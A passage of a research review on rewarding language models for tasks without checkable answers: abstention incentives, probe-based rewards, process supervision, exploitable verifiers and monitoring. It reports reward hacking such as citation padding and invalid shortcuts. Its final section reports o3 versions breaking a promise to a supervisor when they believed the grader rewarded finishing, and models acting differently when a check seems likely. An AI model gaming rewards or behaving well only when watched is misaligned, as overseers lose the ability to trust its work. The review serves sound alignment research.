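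### Admitting when the evidence is missing

An ordinary outcome reward discourages a model from declining to answer. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected reward. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that this selects against declining throughout training.

In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured how training on exact-match answers affects search agents when the documents supporting the correct answer are deleted. The untrained agent declined to answer 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training, it declined only 3% to 14%, depending on the run. However, all the agents tested, including the untrained one, declined only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so training mostly removed a general reluctance to answer.

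The usual remedy is to penalise wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ, then answering is worthwhile only when the probability p of being right satisfies

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 0, the model should always guess. With λ = 1, it should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong, the rule *TIAR* (2026) derives for an earlier method called TruthRL. With λ = 3, it should answer only if its probability of being right is above 75%.

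GRPO can undo this design when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight responses decline and the other six are wrong. The advantage is +1.73 for declining and −0.58 for a wrong answer at every positive value of the penalty λ, so a tiny penalty pushes the model to decline as strongly as a large one. When Yang and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 with ordinary GRPO, the agent was declining 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Their method subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

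They also give a bonus for finding the original source of a fact, and half as much for the articles that lead to it. The bonus depends only on which documents the agent retrieved, not on whether it answers or declines, so it doesn't change when the agent should answer. This neatly combines an evidence-use reward with honesty about uncertainty. The method still needs an answer key, both for the penalty and for identifying the original source. The reward in *Reinforcement Learning for Grounded Response and Abstention under Contextual Evidence* (2026) likewise depends on comparing the model's quoted evidence and its answer with references.

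Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to decline in a setting without formal answers. Yin gave the model causal claims with statistical flaws, such as an overlooked common cause, and told it to act on them. Before training, the model correctly refused 10 of 40 flawed claims. After supervised examples and then GRPO with a language model as judge, it refused all 40 and wrongly refused 1.1% of 281 sound claims.

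The model had already scored 40 out of 40 after training on the supervised examples alone, so the experiment provides no evidence that the reward helped. The training also depended on labels showing which claims deserved a refusal, which were effectively an answer key. When Yin scrambled the pairing of claims and responses in the training data, the model refused 91.1% of the sound claims. Even before training, the model refused 75% to 85% of the flawed claims when Yin explicitly asked it to evaluate them, so training mainly got it to do this without being asked. It almost never checked the numbers behind a claim, before or after training. The study is small, and the raters were language models whose identities Yin did not record.

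A model can also decline for the wrong reason. The model trained with *Evidence-RL* refused a general-knowledge question because the attached image was blank. Declining is honest only if the model lacks what it needs to answer, so rewarding it requires a way to check this.

### Rewards read from internal activations

A model's activations may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its text. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used such signs to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false statements. Their method works in four steps:

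1. The model writes a long answer to a factual question. One probe reads its activations and marks each checkable claim, and a second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
2. If that probability is above a threshold, the model sees the claim in a separate context. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes a suitable response.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for readability and relevance, which the original model provides.
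4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward doesn't use an answer key directly, but Prasad and colleagues trained its probes to imitate a fact checker. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted claims from the model's answers, checked them with web search, and graded the attempted retractions and corrections. The probes approximate these judgments, so they bring information about correct answers into the reward, much as region labels can in an attention reward. Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for having Gemini check every response.

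The full system reduced false claims by 58%, using the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from improvements in the model's own writing, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the text that followed more accurate. Training accounts for only part of the reduction. The untrained model, with the same probes and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained system reached without inserted corrections.

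The probes missed many errors, and the system failed to fix many of the ones they caught. In one breakdown, it caught 56% of the false claims. Of those, it corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%, so it dealt properly with about a third of all false claims. Training and the final evaluation both relied on Gemini's judgments, so any systematic mistakes in those judgments would affect both, though the researchers checked samples by hand.

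The model's activations contained information that its own ratings did not reflect. When the researchers used the probes to choose the best of 256 attempts by the untrained model, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when they used the model's ratings of its attempts from 1 to 10. This result is promising for honesty because a retraction is an admission of uncertainty, and the probes helped select good retractions.

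*The Obfuscation Atlas* discusses how optimizing against an internal signal can make it less informative. To guard against this, Prasad and colleagues applied the reward probes to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new text. They also used ratings for readability and relevance to discourage strange responses, and checked that the model hadn't reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. Scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed close to the original model's, with the largest drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69.2 to 67.2.

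After training, the reward probes selected equally good responses whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's. This suggests that 360 training steps had not made the probes less useful, though Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might.

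## Overseeing tasks that people cannot check

For some tasks, nobody can tell whether a model's answer is right. A radiologist may not know whether a shadow on a scan is cancer, and an official can't know in advance whether a policy will work. But people may still know what evidence a good answer must be based on, and developers could train a model by rewarding it for using that evidence. Experts would only have to recognise what evidence is relevant, which is often easier than finding the answer.

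Such a reward could also catch failures that an answer check misses. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of looking for the disease. Its answers looked right on the kind of data it had trained on. Hiding the lungs would have exposed the problem without anyone needing to know the diagnosis, because the classifier's answers would barely have changed.

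### Judging the steps instead of the answer

Researchers have long compared outcome supervision, which judges the final result, with process supervision, which judges the steps that lead to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison, using school mathematics. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of them wrong, close to the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate worked solutions. But 19.8% of the first model's correct answers came from solutions with a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. The human raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault.

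Uesato and colleagues recommend process supervision where no reliable and complete measure of the outcome exists. They also argue that it reduces the incentive to tamper with feedback. If the reward is users' reported satisfaction, a model can gain by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Process supervision judges each action on its own merits, so the model gets no reward for that later effect. But the people giving the feedback must understand the task. An engineer can train a model to reduce a chip's area and power use without knowing how to lay out a chip, but judging each step of the layout takes expertise.

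For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a reward model, which then scored many solutions to each test problem. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. The researchers did not use either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions.

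Both studies support judging the process, but their labels record whether each step was right. Uesato and colleagues even gave the labellers a reference solution. An evidence-use reward may give full credit to a misreading that a step label would mark wrong. The success of process supervision is therefore not evidence that rewarding a model for looking in the right place would work.

Step-level reward models have also proved riskier to train on than to use for choosing between finished solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) reviews cases in which models trained directly on such scores exploited systematic flaws in them, and Ye, Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy collapse with three different step-level reward models.

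Checking a model's reasoning becomes more necessary as tasks get harder. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* that between 8.2% and 44.1% of leading models' correct answers came from invalid shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search. The rate of shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. In one of the less serious cases, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, so it estimated their size and tested nearby numbers. It found the right primes, which anyone can check by multiplying them. The method counts as a shortcut only because the question was a test of number theory.

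### Evidence checks that are too generous

People who judge evidence will make mistakes, and some mistakes do more harm in training than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a task where a computer can work out exactly which evidence matters. The task is to explain the decisions of a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. The program considers ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. These have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the researchers could check them all. For each decision, they found every minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the others are, but would not if any feature were removed from it.

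The exact reward compares the features that the model cites with these reasons. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any minimal reason, and recall is how fully the citations cover the best-matching reason. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, with deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. If three features settle a decision, a model that cites exactly those three scores 1. If it cites eight features, including those three, its recall is still 1 but its precision is 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

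The researchers then damaged this reward in seven ways and trained a four-billion-parameter model on each version. They also scored every response with the exact reward, but did not use those scores in training. The table gives the true score after training, with two figures where there were two runs. The score before training was 0.731. "Selection error" is the chance that a check ranks the worse of two explanations higher.

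| Reward used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.308 | 0.641 |
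| Similar features treated as one | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| One rule missing from the program | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model identifies the citations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The model exploited the sufficiency and recall rewards, which have no penalty for irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the average number of citations rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the sufficiency reward reached 0.940 on held-out cases, while the true score fell to 0.667. A developer who saw only the training reward would have thought the explanations were nearly perfect.

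Rewarding only the decision failed for a different reason. The model already made the right decision nearly every time, so all its responses received the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The missing rule and the merged features did little or no harm because they rarely changed which of two explanations scored higher, and GRPO-style training depends mostly on that ranking.

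Arunkumar and colleagues describe random errors as merely diluting the signal. That seems too mild, because at error rates of 15% and 30% the model ended up worse than it had started, and about as badly off as with the sufficiency reward. Their case against generous checks depends on a comparison that allows for how often each check ranked explanations wrongly:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error, u is the share of training steps that changed the model, and damage is the loss of true score compared with training on the exact reward. The estimated β is 1.81 for checks that score too high on average and 0.77 for checks that score too low. With s at 0.2 and u at 0.6, the damage would be 0.22 for a check that scores too high and 0.09 for one that scores too low.

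These figures are less reliable than the general pattern. In ten further runs with different software and models, the sufficiency reward always did damage, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Generous checks again did more damage per unit of selection error, though the uncertainty range included no difference. In one case, the damage appeared only after the researchers gave the starting model more preliminary training. If this holds more widely, a generous check that looks safe on a weak model could fail on a stronger one.

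Several of the rewards for images and text share the sufficiency reward's weakness. SelfCite's formula gives its highest score for citing the whole document, and PAPO rewards any dependence on the image, relevant or not. An evidence check needs to penalise irrelevant evidence, as *Evidence-RL* tries to do with its control regions. Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend testing a check on examples of known quality before training with it. Experts could write such examples even for a task they can't solve. For instance, they could add irrelevant findings to a sensible explanation and see whether the score rises. This would test how well the check scores evidence, but not whether the conclusions are right.

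### Using the check only to reject

A developer who doesn't trust a passing score can use the check only to penalise failures. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with incomplete checks, such as a few public tests for a program. A program that fails one of these tests is certainly wrong, but 20% to 67% of the programs that passed were also wrong, depending on the benchmark. The method makes rejected responses less likely and gives no reward to accepted ones. It does nothing when every response in a group fails, because the failures alone don't show what the model should write instead.

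Across five benchmarks, a four-billion-parameter model solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts with this method, compared with 48.9% when GRPO also rewarded passes and 46.9% before training. But a correct answer among 16 attempts is useful only if somebody can recognise it, and people can't do that on these tasks. With a single attempt on one programming benchmark, the method scored 26.9%, barely above the untrained model's 25.0%, while GRPO scored 37.2%.

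The method also depends on the check finding most of the errors. When a language model checked its own mathematics, it caught only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions, and the method's advantage over GRPO nearly disappeared on one model and reversed on the other. An evidence check might reject a diagnosis that ignores the scan, but it would accept most diagnoses that misread it.

### A scan with no confirmed diagnosis

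Suppose a chest scan shows a faint shadow in the right lung. Nobody has done a biopsy, so there is no confirmed diagnosis, but radiologists agree that the answer should depend on the shadow, and they mark it. The probability of each diagnosis, and its dependence reward, might be:

| Diagnosis | Shadow visible | Shadow hidden | Dependence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 0.30 | 0.86 | −1.05 |
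| Infection | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.61 |
| Cancer | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1.61 |

The reward can detect a model that ignores the shadow and answers "no disease" because most patients are healthy. If the patient has cancer, training on this reward would help a little. If the model stops answering "no disease" and the other two diagnoses keep their relative probabilities, the probability of "cancer" rises from 0.20 to 0.29, but that of "infection" rises from 0.50 to 0.71. The reward is the same for both diagnoses, so it can't correct a model that uses the shadow but misinterprets it, just as it can't detect a consistent relabelling of the answers.

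The shadow might also be harmless, for example if two blood vessels overlap in the picture. The correct answer, "no disease", would then still get the lowest reward, even if the model had examined the shadow carefully before dismissing it. Since a healthy-looking region usually doesn't change the diagnosis, training on this reward alone could teach a model to diagnose disease too often.

Suppose the radiologists overlook the shadow and mark an old scar in the left lung. Hiding the scar leaves the probability of "cancer" unchanged, so the cancer diagnosis earns a reward of zero. The probability of "old scarring, no treatment needed" might fall from 0.40 to 0.05, which earns a reward of 2.08. Training would then favour the experts' mistake over the correct diagnosis. Control regions could make this worse, because one of them might cover the real tumour, and the model would then be penalised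 for relying on it.

In the EASE experiments, slightly misplaced marks did little harm but random ones did a lot, even though the models were also rewarded for correct answers. Without a confirmed diagnosis, nothing in the training would correct for a wrong mark, and nobody could tell if accuracy fell.

### Training on tasks with known answers

One way around the problem is to train on tasks with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far it does. A four-billion-parameter model was trained on 5,000 mathematics problems with an outcome reward, and the rate at which another language model preferred its replies to open-ended requests rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training instead on 5,000 open-ended requests, with a reward model that had learned from human preferences, raised the rate to 61.2%. A model trained on 46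 times as many checkable questions reached only 30.3%.

Skills transferred better in the other direction. The model trained on open-ended requests never saw a reference answer, but it scored 79.2% on a mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for the model trained on mathematics. However, the open-ended scores measure which reply a judge prefers, and a judge can prefer a well-written wrong diagnosis. They also don't measure evidence use, which may transfer poorly. In Ye and colleagues' work with artificial plots, that skill hardly carried over even to plots in another visual style.

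Whether a developer can test for transfer depends on why the task is hard to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between tasks where missing information would make the answer certain and tasks where people would disagree even if they had that information. The scan is the first kind, because a biopsy could settle the diagnosis. A developer can train a model on other tasks and then check its diagnoses against later biopsy results. No later result would settle whether a model gives good moral advice, because people would still disagree.

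### Checking a sample of the answers

Developers can also train on any answers that eventually become known, and even a few may help a lot. In Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, true answers to 1% of the questions largely prevented a model from persuading its judge to reach false verdicts. *TraPO* (2025) uses a small labelled set to anchor the rewards on unlabelled problems. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *GeoMin* that a similar approach with labels for 10% of the problems outperformed training with labels for all of them.

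Which answers people check also matters. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained models on majority votes but replaced the votes with true answers on some questions. Training still collapsed when they picked those questions at random. It went best when they picked the questions where the true answer changed the GRPO advantages most.

Suppose five of eight responses say "infection" and three give the correct answer, "cancer". Rewarding the majority answer gives each "infection" response an advantage of +0.77 and each "cancer" response −1.29. Rewarding the true answer reverses both signs. The distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.66, the largest possible for eight responses. If no response had said "cancer" and the majority was still wrong, using the true answer would only reduce every advantage to zero, and the distance would be 2.83. A check is therefore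 most useful when the majority is wrong but some responses are right.

A developer can't calculate this distance without knowing the answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it, partly from the model's activations. With true answers for 20% of the questions, their method clearly beat majority voting and came much closer to the results of training with every answer.

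In medicine, developers rarely get to choose which cases have confirmed answers. Doctors order biopsies for shadows that look dangerous, so the confirmed cases are not typical of the rest. Old scans with known outcomes have a similar problem, since they come from earlier machines and from patients who returned for follow-up. A model could learn to read the confirmed scans well and still misread the ones that nobody checks. The three labelling studies don't test this, because their checked and unchecked questions came from the same collections, and the unchecked ones were simply questions whose existing answers were hidden.

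### Monitoring and early stopping

Developers can also measure evidence use without rewarding it. Arunkumar and colleagues could detect the padding with their exact score because they weren't training the model on it. For a real task, developers would have only an imperfect measure, but even a simple one can be useful. In the experiments with the sufficiency reward, the number of cited features began to climb within the first third of training, while the length of the explanations looked normal. Developers don't need to know the correct answer to count citations, or to compare an answer with its honest ceiling, which is the most independent support that can be claimed from its sources.

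A monitor will miss some failures. Ren and colleagues' automatic judge for finding shortcuts in reasoning caught only 61% of those that human experts had identified. Probes can also become less accurate as the model changes, though those in *Features as Rewards* still worked after 360 training steps. If developers keep retraining until the monitor detects no problem, they are selecting models that pass it, which brings back some of the pressure they had removed.

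Early stopping is the easiest option. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes warning signs that developers use to halt training before a model exploits its reward too far. Stopping in time is often worthwhile, since Wang and colleagues' models, trained on majority votes, improved before they collapsed. The votes in those runs became steadily less accurate before the sharp decline, but a developer would need the correct answers to see that.

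A safe stopping point may not exist. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how true quality changes as a flawed reward model picks the best response from larger and larger sets. In some cases, quality fell from the start. In others, it fell or stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly rose. These results come from selecting responses, not from training, but they show that the usual pattern of improvement followed by decline isn't guaranteed. A developer could reuse a stopping point that worked on checkable tasks, but would have to assume that the decline begins at the same time on tasks people cannot check.

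### Models that learn what the grader wants

All of these options assume that a model handles tasks people cannot check in much the same way as tasks they can check. This is reasonable up to a point, because the same weights process both. But the model may have learned to do whatever it predicts will be rewarded, in which case its behaviour could change when nobody can grade the answer.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers gave the models false beliefs by training them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy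 of each version, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For a second copy, the documents swapped these preferences.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its work. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. As training went on, the models also sided with the grader more often in conflicts over trivial coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Their behavior changed much less when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved.

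The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from coding tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. The documents may also have affected the models in ways the researchers couldn't rule out. But a second honesty test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar result, and another model became much more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes after it was trained to cheat on tests.

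Evidence use also has to be graded, so a model might learn to examine the marked part of a scan only when a check seems likely, and otherwise go back to guessing. Good results on checkable tasks would not reveal this, because those are the tasks where grading seems most likely. Reading the model's reasoning might not reveal it either. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's activations found signs that it was considering a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one.

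Their method suggests a more direct test, which they did not run. A developer could train one copy of a model to believe that graders check its use of evidence, and another to believe that they check only its style. The developer could then hide the shadow on the same scans for both copies and compare how much their diagnoses change. A large difference would mean that the model's use of evidence depends on whether it expects a check. The test would not require knowing the correct diagnoses.
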